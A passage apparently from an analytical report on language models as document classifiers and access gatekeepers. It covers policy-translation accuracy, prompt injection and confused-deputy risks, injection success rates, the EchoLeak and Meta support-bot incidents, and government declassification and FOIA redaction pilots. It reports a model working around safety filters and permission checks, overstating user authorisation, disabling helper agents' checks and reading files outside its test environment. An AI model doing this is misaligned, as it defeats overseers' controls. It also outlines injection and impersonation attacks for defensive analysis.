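Another part of the study is closer to office life, where nobody hands the decision-maker exactly the right rule. The researchers used software to search the whole rulebook for the rule most similar to each email, then gave that rule to the model. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell to between 52% and 59%, depending on the search method and the prompt, compared with 50% for chance and at least 80% when the model had no rule at all. The search often matched names or email addresses rather than the substance of the request, and the model then followed an irrelevant rule. Giving it the entire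 rulebook raised accuracy to between 78% and 85%, which was still no better than giving it no rules.

### Models that apply a rule they are given

Two other systems avoid the problem of missing policy by giving the model the full policy. Zisad's fine-tuned model for homework requests was 98.5% accurate, compared with 58.5% for an attribute-based system and 14.5% for a role-based one. The two conventional systems did badly because they did not check conditions such as the number of reviews. A policy gate containing Zisad's seven written policies would have scored 100%.

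The model may have learned the policies, but its published scores don't establish that it did. A program that allowed every upload and refused everything else could get exactly the same scores. This would happen if the test had 200 requests: 26 uploads, 3 requests from students to replace their own homework, and 171 requests that should be refused. The program's only mistakes would be wrongly refusing the 3 replacement requests.

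Li and colleagues trained models to write out a permission check before answering. These models had a harder task, because some users held a valid permission for the wrong subject. An earlier method, which only put the permission labels in the model's instructions, mostly stopped users with no permissions but failed to stop 79% to 100% of the requests from users with the wrong permission. After Li and colleagues' training, at most 0.14% of those requests got through. When they inserted a false statement into one model's written check, such as that the permissions did not match, the model went from refusing nothing to refusing everything. This suggests that the written check controls the answer.

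The training made one of the three models less accurate for legitimate users. On a general knowledge test, it answered 57% of permitted questions correctly, compared with 67% after ordinary fine-tuning. The smallest model still answered 6.5% of questions from visitors with no permissions, whereas a policy gate would have blocked all of them.

### Turning written policy into rules

A model can also write the access rules and leave the decisions to a policy gate. Someone can then read the rules before they take effect, but any mistake the reader misses in a rule will affect every request that rule covers.

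Early studies in this area give little evidence of whether the access rules written by models worked. Sonune, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *LMN*, had GPT-3.5 translate policies into attribute-based rules and scored the rules largely by how closely their wording resembled a reference version. A rule that lets nurses read "records" would score nearly as well as one that lets them read "their own patients' records".

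Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, tested what model-written rules permit. They gave models 375 written requirements to translate into Cedar, a language for access rules. Software can check Cedar rules mathematically against every possible request, rather than just a sample. Separate checks covered requests that the rules wrongly allowed, requests that they wrongly refused, and rules that refused everything.

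Cedar accepted the rules GPT-6 Astra wrote for 98% of the requirements and those Claude Opus 5 wrote for all of them. But the rules passed every check for only 34% of the requirements with GPT-6 Astra and 31% with Claude Opus 5. Both models came out in 2026, so the low scores aren't due to outdated technology. The models had one attempt each, with no worked examples or feedback.

Under one requirement in the collection, a finance manager can make a payment only in business hours, and only with an approved invoice unless she is on the corporate network. The intended rule is

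manager AND business hours AND (approved invoice OR corporate network)

A natural mistake is to write the exception as a separate permission:

(manager AND business hours AND approved invoice) OR (manager AND corporate network)

Cedar accepts both versions. Under the second, a manager on the corporate network can pay an unapproved invoice at midnight, because the exception also removes the limit on hours.

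Some of the failures may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. A reader could take "unless" to lift both restrictions, which would make the second version correct. GPT-5.5 wrote the requirements, another automated system produced the checks, and people reviewed only a sample of them. The ambiguity is a weakness of the test, but it would also be a problem in an office, since security staff write ambiguous sentences too.

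Specific feedback helped considerably. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, which then got 43% of the requirements fully right. When they told it which checks it had failed and gave an example of a request it had decided wrongly, the figure rose to 64%. Telling it only that it had failed added two points. But somebody must first write the checks, which requires knowing exactly what the policy should permit. *AutoCedar* (2026) notes that existing collections of written policies lack authoritative rules to check a translation against.

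Dropping a condition from an access rule can do more harm than the labelling errors in the clinic experiment. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, describe how "the assigned nurse" can become "any nurse" in a generated rule. In Thornton and colleagues' clinic, 367 of the 2,520 requests came from people with a listed role but no authorised relationship with the patient. If the gate's rule had not required that relationship, the gate would have released all 367. Errors in the worst set of model-written labels led it to release 64.

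Such a rule is also hard to notice because it runs without errors and gives access to every nurse who should have it, so nobody complains. Only a test in which a nurse who should not have access requests it would reveal the gap.

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy at Apple measured how often this happens in a very small number of cases. With a single simple prompt, Claude included the ownership condition in two of the five rules that needed one, and the status condition, such as "pending", in five of nine. Their own system breaks each sentence into who, what and under which conditions, generates a rule, and sends it back for correction if an expected condition is missing. It got all 14 cases right.

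The system produced rules that passed every test for 50.3% of the 372 policy sentences, compared with 15.3% for the simple prompt. Most of the gap arose because the simple prompt produced a rule for only 77 sentences. On those 77, the system scored 91% and the simple prompt 74%. The system wrote its tests from its own reading of each sentence, so if it misread one, the rule and the test could be wrong in the same way.

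People also find it difficult to write access rules. In *Reparo*, Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 228 public software projects that use one of three languages for access rules. The developers' own rules failed the language's official validation tool in 41% to 56% of the projects, depending on the language. The researchers built a system in which a model writes new rules and corrects them using the tool's error messages. It produced valid rules for at least 99% of the projects. Each project took about five minutes and cost at most $1.57.

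That result clearly favors the machine on form, but the frontier models in Zhou and colleagues' test had also reliably produced valid output. To judge the decisions, Mostofa and colleagues had a different model read the same code and documentation and write test requests. The new rules gave the expected answers in at least 98% of tests in one language, but only 76% to 80% in another. People reviewed 390 of the test requests and confirmed 92% to 97%, so faulty tests explain only part of the shortfall.

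Evidence of what the rules should be was also scattered. In one bookshop program, a code comment says that a publisher called Dante may open a particular book belonging to William. A model can find that comment and write a rule for it, but it can't tell whether the exception still applies or whether anyone with authority approved it.

### Whose answer counts as right

These studies seem to disagree about whether models make good access decisions because they measured agreement with different things. Nearly everyone agrees on the answers to some of the phone requests. For example, a camera app needs the camera, and a model can learn that from its training data. HIPAA is also a public norm, though applying it takes more skill. On questions like these, a more capable model should do better, and it makes sense to compare models with each other and with experts.

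The only authority on a personal preference is the person who holds it. A model has to learn her wishes from her, and she may describe them badly or change her mind when she hears an argument. How well GPT-4o did with phone permissions therefore depends partly on whether it is judged against users' first answers or their second. Users often came to agree with the model, but that finding doesn't apply to a company, because a phone's owner is entitled to make a careless choice about her own contacts and an employee has no such right over the payroll file.

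An organisation's policy can differ from both common practice and the wishes of the people it governs. The low match rates for access-control lists show how poorly models guess such a policy when given only part of it. The Karlsruhe test was meant to compare models' answers with a policy of this kind, but its reference answers didn't come from a real organisation, so the 98% result can't show how well a model would follow a real company's policy.

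Organisations can close much of this gap by supplying both the policy and checked examples of how to apply it. Zhou and colleagues tried this with one invented organisation, whose rules covered six actions such as reading, editing and approving a document. Their general-purpose version of Qwen3.5-9B translated only 8% of the organisation's requirements correctly. After training on 1,024 verified examples, it got 243 of 256 new combinations right (95%). The test was narrow, since the vocabulary and types of rule stayed the same. An organisation would also have to find the 13 incorrect policies before putting them into force. It could do so with the same formal checks if it had written those checks.

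## Adversarial tests and reported security incidents

The experiments on labelling and access show how often models make mistakes when nobody is trying to cause them. A gatekeeper also has to deal with people who want it to fail. In the clinic experiment, GPT-5.4's labels let through few forbidden requests, but they were the same ones in every run, so a dishonest employee who found one could open the document whenever she liked.

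An accuracy score averages a model's performance over the requests that happen to arrive, but an attacker can choose what to request. She can search for a case that the model gets wrong, lie about who she is or why she needs the file, or plant text that changes the model's behaviour. A model that does better on ordinary cases isn't necessarily harder to deceive, so an organisation has to measure accuracy and resistance to deception separately. Likewise, a help-desk worker who never misfiles a ticket may still believe a plausible impostor.

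### Instructions hidden in the material

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the material it must judge as one stream of text. In a direct attack, the attacker types her own instructions to the model. In an indirect attack, she has no access to the system, so she puts them in something the model will read later, such as an email or a CV.

In both data classification and access control, an attacker may be able to write the text that the model reads. An employee who wrote a report and wants to take it out of the building could hide a sentence in it to get it a lower label. In access decisions, the applicant usually writes the justification.

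In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C compares prompt injection with an older attack, SQL injection. SQL is a language for sending commands to databases. An insecurely built website pastes whatever a visitor types into such a command, so a visitor who types part of a command where her name should go can make the database run it. These attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites. The proper remedy is the parameterised query, which keeps the visitor's text separate from the command so that the database can never run the text as a command.

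Language models have no built-in separation between instructions and data. A model predicts the next token from all the text before it, including both the administrator's rule and the stranger's document. Developers can train a model to give priority to its instructions, mark where outside material begins and ends, or scan that material for suspicious phrases. David C considers such measures worthwhile but incomplete, and is especially wary of blocking known phrases because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He concludes that prompt injection may never be completely fixed, and that a language model may not be suitable for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

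Parameterised queries are guaranteed by design to stop SQL injection, while better training only makes attacks on a language model less likely to work. Human clerks offer no guarantee either, since a forged memo from the director arrives in the same in-tray as genuine ones. This difference is therefore a better argument against replacing ordinary software with a model than against replacing a person with one.

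### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. If the clinic's labelling model can open every chart and send email, a patient who can't open other people's charts could send the clinic a letter containing a planted instruction to fetch them. If the model follows the instruction, it fetches the charts for him. The policy gate receives only the model's request and correctly allows it, because the model has permission.

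Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit what a deceived model could do. The analysis includes a rule from an online exchange between the software developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. Under this rule, the clinic's model could open only what the patient could while it read the patient's letter.

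How much it helps to restrict a model's privileges depends on the model's job. A model that labels documents one at a time doesn't need to open other files or send anything, so without those privileges, an instruction planted in a document could at worst get that document mislabeled. That is still a serious failure if the document's author wanted the wrong label. Restricting privileges doesn't solve the problem for a model that makes access decisions, because an applicant only has to persuade it to answer "allow" to get access.

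### How often injection works

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, has some of the most detailed recent figures. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model. The security firm Gray Swan ran the test behind these figures, using a benchmark it had created with British and American government institutes and several model developers. Gray Swan holds public competitions in which people write injection attacks against leading models. For the benchmark, it chose 1,804 attacks that tended to work on more than one model and arranged them in 37 scenarios. The attacks try to make an AI agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leak private data, destroy files or send money.

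| Model | Attack succeeds within 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest attack success rate, 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1's rates are based on only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs. In 23% of those runs, a safety filter passed the task to an older model, Opus 4.8, which resisted attacks about as well. Anthropic had also switched off its injection-specific protections, so its products may do better than the table shows.

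Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time when the agent operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% of the time when it was coding, and 0.0% of the time when it called other software directly. A gatekeeper that reads a request and looks up a record is closest to the last case, which is encouraging. But the attackers in this test wanted data, money or damage. Someone who wants a lower classification label or an undeserved "allow" may have an easier time, because a slightly wrong label doesn't look like a harmful act.

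Nobody wrote these attacks specifically for Fable 5.1. Anthropic reports only on models that the competitions did not target, because targeted models typically do worse on attacks tailored to them. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but it also implies that an attacker who spent a few weeks on Fable 5.1 should expect a success rate above 1.0%.

The rates also depend on when the test took place. In July, Opus 5 had an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts, according to The Decoder. By September its rate was 4.8%, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 newer attacks to its report and changed some test conditions. Fable 5's rate rose from 2.8% to 6.5%.

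OpenAI's figures come from a different test than Gray Swan's, so the two can't be ranked against each other. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks in October but 97.13% of indirect ones, which means it failed against roughly one indirect attack in 35. If a gatekeeper showed the same pattern, whoever wrote the documents it reads would be a greater threat than the person asking for access.

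Resisting injection is also different from resisting a lie. Anthropic's audit found that Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards, accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. Yet Mythos 5.1 was harder to attack by injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a similar split. The model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test reported, but in tests of coding and computer use it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. The most common kind of attacker a gatekeeper will meet is an applicant who falsely says that her manager has approved the request, and injection scores show little about how well a model would resist her.

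### Attackers who can try again

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At GPT-6 Sol's rate of about 2.9%, an attacker would have better than even odds of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts. At Fable 5.1's rate of five in 7,124, the attacker would need nearly 1,000 attempts, but could make that many in an afternoon by emailing every employee of a large company. Anthropic warns that an attacker can send the same message to a thousand inboxes and doesn't need to care whose assistant obeys it.

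Repeated attacks succeed less often than they would if attempts were independent, which helps the defender. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack on that model succeeds 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate would reach 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%. With Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, attacks on an agent operating a computer through its screen succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt. VentureBeat reports that the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. Independent attempts would have raised it to practically 100%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

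Some tasks apparently withstand every attack, while others fail quickly, so an average over all tasks is a poor guide to any single one. An organisation would need to test the task it plans to hand over. Newer models start from far lower attack success rates, but the Gray Swan figures for Fable 5.1 cover only the first 15 attempts, over which the rates rise about as fast as the formula predicts.

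An impostor can retry against people too, and since they vary, he may well reach a more trusting help desk agent on another call. But each call takes him several minutes, and staff may recognise his voice or warn one another. If the target uses a widely sold model, he can rent the same model and rehearse in private until something works, which he can't do with a particular clerk. The target's logs would then contain only the one successful request.

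Defenders have one advantage with a model, because they can correct every copy at once, while a warning memo reaches only the staff who read it. An attack that worked in rehearsal may also fail on the live system, because the attacker can't see the organisation's own instructions, so he may have to refine it there. David C therefore advises organisations to log a model's failed attempts to use its tools, which can expose an attack early.

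None of these tests used the same deceptions on people, so they can't show whether a model that fails on 1% of attacks is easier or harder to fool than the person it would replace.

### Too much access, in two senses

A model can give people too much access, as the models in the clinic experiment did when they put too many roles on an access-control list. It can also have too much access itself. Anyone who compares a model's decisions with the policy will notice the wrong grants, but the model's own excess access may cause no errors for months, until somebody deceives the model or it malfunctions. The damage then depends on how much the model can reach.

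Simon Willison (2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to text from untrusted people, and a means of sending data out. A model that classifies an organisation's files must have access to private data, and it will usually be exposed to untrusted text because organisations receive many of their files from outsiders. Only the means of sending data out can be left out, and a model that just labels files has little need for it. An assistant that also answers questions, drafts emails and fetches web pages is harder to confine.

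A model may also exceed its intended access without any attacker. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found rare cases in which the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it launched helper agents with their permission checks turned off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs monitored, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. During external testing, it also exploited a flaw in its test environment to read files outside it, which Anthropic rated as low severity. Even at these low rates, a model that handles a million requests a day could produce dozens of such cases. Administrators who set a model's permissions should therefore also check what it actually accesses.

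### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is designed to answer employees' questions using their organisation's data, including emails, stored files, Teams chats and internal SharePoint documents, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw they named EchoLeak, which let an outsider steal such data by sending one email.

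The employee did not have to open a link or do anything else with the message. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, describe how the attack chained several weaknesses, getting past a Microsoft filter designed to catch injected instructions and another that removed suspicious links. Copilot then treated the stranger's text as an instruction, gathered private data and sent it outside the organization. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and had fixed it by June.

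The model followed a stranger's instructions, and the filters that should have protected it also failed. Copilot's permissions made these failures dangerous, because it could read internal files and outside mail in the same session and had a way to send data out. The researchers told TechRepublic that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data at all, which is close to the rule that Willison and Bista proposed.

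The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) found no evidence that criminals had used the flaw. This is somewhat reassuring, but less so than it would be for an attack that victims could notice, because employees have nothing to report when a theft requires no action from them.

### Copilot and the confidential emails

A bug, not an attacker, caused the next Copilot incident. Organisations can set a policy that stops Copilot from processing emails with a given sensitivity label, but in early 2026 its chat feature was summarising some of these emails anyway. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* dates the discovery to 21 January and reports that the bug affected the Sent and Drafts folders but not the inbox. Sent messages often quote the emails they answer, so the bug probably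 exposed some incoming mail too.

Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* attributes the fault to a code error. The labels were correct and the organisations had set the right policy, but ordinary software failed to enforce it. The model then did what the user asked with text it should never have received. A more accurate classifier would not have prevented this, and a policy gate with a similar bug would have failed just as consistently.

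Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026) reports Microsoft's statement that nobody saw information they were not already authorised to see, and replies that this misses the purpose of the labels. The summaries came from the user's own Sent and Drafts folders, so they probably exposed little to other people. But the customers' rule covered programs as well as people, and for about four weeks Copilot processed text that customers had told Microsoft to keep from it. That is wrongful disclosure by the definition used here, even if no human read anything new.

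### Assistants that let in the wrong person

Meta is the clearest case so far of a company that replaced human gatekeepers with a model and then had to switch it off. In March 2026 it introduced an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* says the assistant was meant to take over routine account recovery, including password resets, from human agents. Slow recovery was a real problem, and Krebs on Security (2026) quotes another security blog's complaint that recovering a valuable account could take weeks.

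Hackers found that they could take over somebody else's account by asking the assistant to link it to their own email address and then resetting the password. SecurityWeek reports that Meta told officials in Maine that the attack may have affected 20,225 people. The accounts included those of the Obama White House, the cosmetics chain Sephora and a senior member of the US Space Force. The intruders posted AI-generated images from the White House account, and other hackers took short account names with an alleged resale value of more than $500,000. The hackers could also have read private messages, phone numbers and dates of birth, although Meta doesn't know whether they did.

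Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, says that the AI tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". Meta blames a bug in separate code, which did not check whether the email address the requester gave belonged to the account. According to Meta, intruders could not log in to accounts protected by two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password.

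Meta has an interest in clearing its assistant, but outside experts also doubted that anyone had tricked the model in a sophisticated way. Willison (2026) thought the case hardly counted as prompt injection and objected that Meta had given a chatbot the power to bypass the whole recovery process. The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot* also blamed giving chatbots account-level permissions.

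Bad code and excessive permissions may both explain the incident. Because the assistant could start a reset by itself, the missing email check would have been the main barrier between a stranger and an account. A human agent with the same tool might have made the same mistake, but might also have questioned why the Obama White House wanted to use a new address. A company that removes its agents loses that possible safeguard. Human agents may not be a reliable safeguard, however. Clorox alleges that a contractor's staff gave credentials to an impostor.

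Reports conflict on how long hackers were able to exploit the flaw. Meta says that it discovered the flaw on 31 May and disabled the tool the same day. *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that messages between hackers suggested the method had worked for several months. The Next Web reports that some users were still losing accounts after a Meta spokesman had announced a fix. The single flaw worked on thousands of accounts, whereas one gullible human agent can only give away the accounts of the people who happen to reach him.

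Other companies' support assistants have had related faults. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, describes two found by Inti De Ceukelaire, a researcher at the security company Intigriti. He made a support chatbot treat him as a genuine customer by forging the sender's address on a message. He also found that some chatbots would send a fraudulent email to a third person from the company's trusted address. The supporting software failed to check who was asking, the model wrote what a stranger told it to, and the company had allowed the chatbot to send the result.

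The only reported cost in those cases was the more than $50,000 in rewards that the companies paid De Ceukelaire for finding flaws. He did the work over a few weekends without automated tools, which suggests that such flaws were not hard to find in 2026, at least for an expert.

### What the incidents leave uncounted

None of these reports gives a failure rate. Meta's figure of 20,225 is an upper bound on the number of people affected, since some of those resets may have come from the accounts' real owners. Calculating a rate would also require the number of recoveries the assistant handled. Wrongful resets would be at most 0.2% of the total if the assistant had also completed ten million genuine ones, and at most 17% if it had completed 100,000. Measuring its resistance to deception would also require a count of the impostors it turned away, as it would for human help desks.

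The same numbers are missing for the human agents whom the assistant replaced. Some of them surely gave accounts to impostors too, one at a time. News outlets cover embarrassing failures by AI systems but usually not an agent who resets the wrong password, so a collection of press reports will make models look worse than people even if they are equally reliable.

Other gaps make models look better than they are. Companies can report only the leaks they discover, and a theft like EchoLeak might go unnoticed. Wrongful refusals are hardly reported. If Meta's assistant also locked thousands of genuine owners out of their accounts, no law required Meta to report this to Nebraska's attorney general. Researchers who earn rewards for finding flaws make models look worse, because they choose the systems that look weakest and have no reason to publish a list of the ones that withstood attack.

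## Government pilots in declassification, redaction and classification

An agency that tests a system on its own files can count successes as well as failures, because it knows how many documents the system handled and its staff can check a sample. The US State Department did this in 2023 and published the results. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has mostly published figures on speed, and the Pentagon's pilot is too new to have results.

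### Old secrets at the State Department

Executive Order 13526 automatically declassifies historically valuable records after 25 years unless a review finds a reason to keep them secret. Each year, State Department reviewers go through more than 100,000 cables, which are formal messages between Washington and its posts abroad. Jeffery Charlston, who heads the review programme, wrote in the historians' magazine Perspectives (2023) that the annual number would exceed 650,000 by 2030.

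Before the pilot, a reviewer opened every cable and marked it "declassify" or "exempt" (kept secret). Eric Stein, a senior records official, told a federal advisory committee that staff declassified 98% to 99% of what they reviewed, which made him wonder why the work needed so many people (Office of Government Information Services, *FOIA Advisory Committee Meeting*, transcript, 2023).

The pilot began in October 2022 and took five data scientists three months. They used a classifier trained on reviewers' decisions on cables from 1995 and 1996. On cables from 1997, its decisions matched the reviewers' about 96% of the time, and it would have cut the manual work by up to 63%. Because the pilot used a classifier rather than a chatbot, the results are evidence about a way of dividing work between software and people, and only indirectly about language models.

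The classifier gives each cable a score from 0 to 1. A low score means that the cable resembles ones that reviewers declassified, and a high score means that it resembles ones they exempted. The department set two cut-offs. The software marks cables that score below 0.10 for declassification and those above 0.90 as exempt, and a reviewer reads the rest. The department can therefore declassify a low-scoring cable without anyone reading it, unless a spot check picks it.

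A score of 0.10 does not mean a 10% chance that the cable is sensitive. In the 1997 test, reviewers had exempted only about 0.7% of the cables that the model confidently declassified. The department chose its cut-offs by looking at errors in testing, so it never had to treat the score as a probability. The language models failed at that step when Gupta had them sort support tickets.

The referred cables were often hard for people too. Perspectives describes ambiguous content on which experts might disagree. The software also had trouble with secrets belonging to another agency, which the State Department has to refer to that agency anyway.

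### Two rounds of checks

The department first put the system to real use on its 121,536 classified cables from 1998. *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests* (Stehle, Gersch and colleagues, 2024), a poster by department staff, reports the model's decisions and two rounds of checks by reviewers. Between the rounds, the data scientists retrained the model on the reviewers' decisions.

| | First run | After retraining |
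|---|---|---|
| Model confidently declassified | 60% | 91% |
| Model confidently exempted | 1% | 1% |
| Model unsure, referred to a person | 39% | 8% |
| Reviewers agreed with declassifications | 99.9% of 1,587 checked | 99.5% of 2,037 checked |
| Reviewers agreed with exemptions | 86.9% of 1,427 checked | 58.1% of 405 checked |

The share of decisions the model made confidently rose from 61% to 92%, which spared the department most of the reading. The model's decision to declassify was final for 80% of the cables. People decided the other 20%, including every cable that stayed secret. The model could therefore wrongly release a cable that no one had read, but only a person could wrongly withhold one.

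The department declassified 98% of the 1998 cables, so releasing all of them unread would have matched 98% of the outcomes. Stehle and colleagues put the accuracy of the predictions they accepted at 99%, plus or minus one percentage point, and the low end of that range is no better than releasing everything. The model was still much better than chance at identifying cables that needed to stay secret. Reviewers upheld about 1,240 of its first 1,427 exemptions, while a random selection of that many cables would have contained only about 30 that needed to stay secret.

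The check on declassifications gives a rough estimate of how many cables were wrongly declassified. Reviewers disagreed with about 10 of the 2,037 declassifications they read, presumably because they would have exempted those cables. The model's decision stood for about 97,000 cables, so at the same rate about 480 of them should have stayed secret. People exempted about 2,400 cables, so on these figures the process caught five in six of the cables that reviewers would have withheld. Because the estimate rests on only about ten disagreements, the share missed could be anywhere from one in twelve to just over one in four.

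Retraining may also have helped less than the jump to 92% suggests. Reviewers disagreed with about one declassification in 1,000 in the first run and five in 1,000 in the second. If the second run cleared everything that the first had cleared, reviewers would have withheld about one in 80 (1.25%) of the additional cables. They would have withheld 2% of the whole collection, so the model chose these additional cables little better than random selection would have. The samples are small, and some of this could be chance.

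The 58.1% was well below the 85% the department had expected. Stehle and colleagues traced the gap to reviewers misinterpreting the declassification guidance, and report that they resolved it by reinforcing the policy with them. Comparing the reviewers' decisions with the model's was therefore useful for finding the reviewers' mistake. But the poster doesn't give a corrected agreement rate, so it's unclear how many of the 170 disputed exemptions the reviewers later accepted. If the reviewers were too ready to release cables that the model had exempted, they may also have been too ready to approve its declassifications, which would make the 99.5% too high.

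The State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024) says that staff loaded the model's predictions into the software that reviewers work in, so some of the agreement may also come from automation bias. The poster doesn't show how often two reviewers agree on the same cable, so there is no human baseline for comparison. Stein told the advisory committee that the pilot treated the earlier human decisions as perfect, which he called a risk.

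Even so, the department had a reasonable case for going ahead. The executive order's deadline applies whether or not staff have finished reading, so an office that falls behind could end up releasing everything. Catching five in six secrets is much better than that. The secrets were also 25 years old, so leaking them would usually do less harm than a leak from a current file.

### What happened to the cables afterwards

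By June 2024 the State Department had used the model to review 450,000 cables and had started publishing the declassified ones in its online reading room. It was also trying the model on other kinds of files, improving the part that spots other agencies' secrets, and designing a dashboard to monitor performance. The department reports an 80% cut in the volume that people have to read, but gives no error rates for post-1998 cables.

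Those error rates matter because each new year of cables includes subjects that were not in the model's training data. For example, one model was trained on cables from 1995 to 1997, before the bombings of two American embassies in East Africa in August 1998. To address this, the department has people review a sample from each new year and retrains the model on their decisions. It has also considered asking its historians to brief the data scientists on the events of the period. This approach requires the department to keep skilled reviewers, because their decisions are the only source of new training examples.

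The department also chose cables, an easy type of record to start with. They have a consistent format and have been digital from the beginning, while emails and their attachments are far less orderly. The department also had several years of recent human decisions on cables to learn from. Cables rarely contain personal correspondence, so reviewers seldom had to black out part of one and release the rest.

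### AI in public-records offices

Federal agencies routinely black out parts of documents under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request agency records. Agencies can withhold only exempt material, such as personal details, trade secrets or national security information, and are supposed to respond within 20 days. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the backlog of requests reached a record in fiscal 2025 and the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to answer a simple request.

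OGIS's *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) covers the 15 cabinet departments and 10 independent agencies. Their full-time FOIA staff fell by 16% between fiscal 2024 and 2025, and their backlogs grew by 27%.

Agencies are turning to AI to make up the difference. Yildirim (2026), in *Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover*, summarises a Washington Post investigation of the tools. Customs and Border Protection is buying one from Google, the Interior Department uses Microsoft's, and the Justice Department uses Veritone's. Employees still review the AI's recommendations.

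Critics expect these tools to withhold too much. David Cullier, a FOIA expert at the University of Florida, told the Post that AI could give the government "a very powerful tool for secrecy". Abigail Kunkler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, says in FedScoop's *Homeland Security plans to add more AI to FOIA processing* that agencies already redact too much, and that AI trained on their past responses will learn to do the same.

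Kunkler's argument is strong for a classifier that learns from old decisions, as the State Department's did. That model was overprotective. In the 1997 test it was right about only 81% of the cables it exempted, and the department prevented harm by having a person confirm every exemption. The argument is weaker for a language model that works from written instructions, because an agency can tell it to release whatever the law doesn't protect. But the officials who write those instructions have more incentive to prevent leaks than needless redactions, because a leaked name embarrasses the agency, while a needless redaction usually goes unnoticed since the requester can't see what is under it.

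The same release can redact too much in some places and too little in others. Yildirim cites the government's release of files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Representative Jamie Raskin complained of "tons of completely unnecessary redactions" in the files, while other passages exposed information about victims.

Human review is a weaker safeguard when fewer people are available to do it. FedScoop reports that more than 600 FOIA specialists have left the federal government since the start of President Trump's second term, nearly 100 of them from the Department of Homeland Security. That department received over a million requests in fiscal 2025 and ended the year with 245,572 pending. Kunkler doubts that the remaining staff can check an AI's work carefully while under pressure to be efficient.

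Homeland Security has classed its planned redaction tool as "not high-impact", which exempts it from some of the government's risk-management requirements for AI. Another of its systems, RelativityOne, learns from reviewers' decisions and can then tag documents as relevant or irrelevant to a request by itself. The department's public inventory lists RelativityOne as a knowledge retrieval system and doesn't mention this ability. Automatic tagging deserves at least as much attention as redaction, because a requester can see redactions and appeal them but may never learn that a document wrongly tagged as irrelevant exists.

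There is little public information about how well any of these tools work. Since 2023, senior FOIA officials have had to report whether they use machine learning or similar technology for searches or redactions, according to MuckRock, a public records news site. The requirement does not cover how often the technology makes mistakes.

### The health department's redaction pilot

The HHS pilot is more relevant here because its tool uses large language models. HHS (2025) announced in a contract notice that it planned to pay the company Anata $3,678,300 for a six-month trial, without competing bids. It cited its backlog and the legal risk from lawsuits over unanswered requests.

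HHS's *OS* (2026), a privacy assessment of the Anata system, describes a model that reads a record together with the department's guidance and suggests which passages to black out and which exemption applies. Authorised staff accept, edit or add redactions before the software applies them. The system was still in its test phase in summer 2026.

The assessment also shows that a redaction tool needs access to a large amount of sensitive data. The department expects the system to hold personal information about a million people or more, and tests its accuracy on real records. The department also keeps an internal log for 18 months, which can include the exact text of each redaction. Auditors can use this log to find needless redactions, but it also collects in one place the passages the department withheld from the public, so anyone who can read it has far more access than most tasks require.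 The copies sent to the department's general monitoring systems omit the redacted text.

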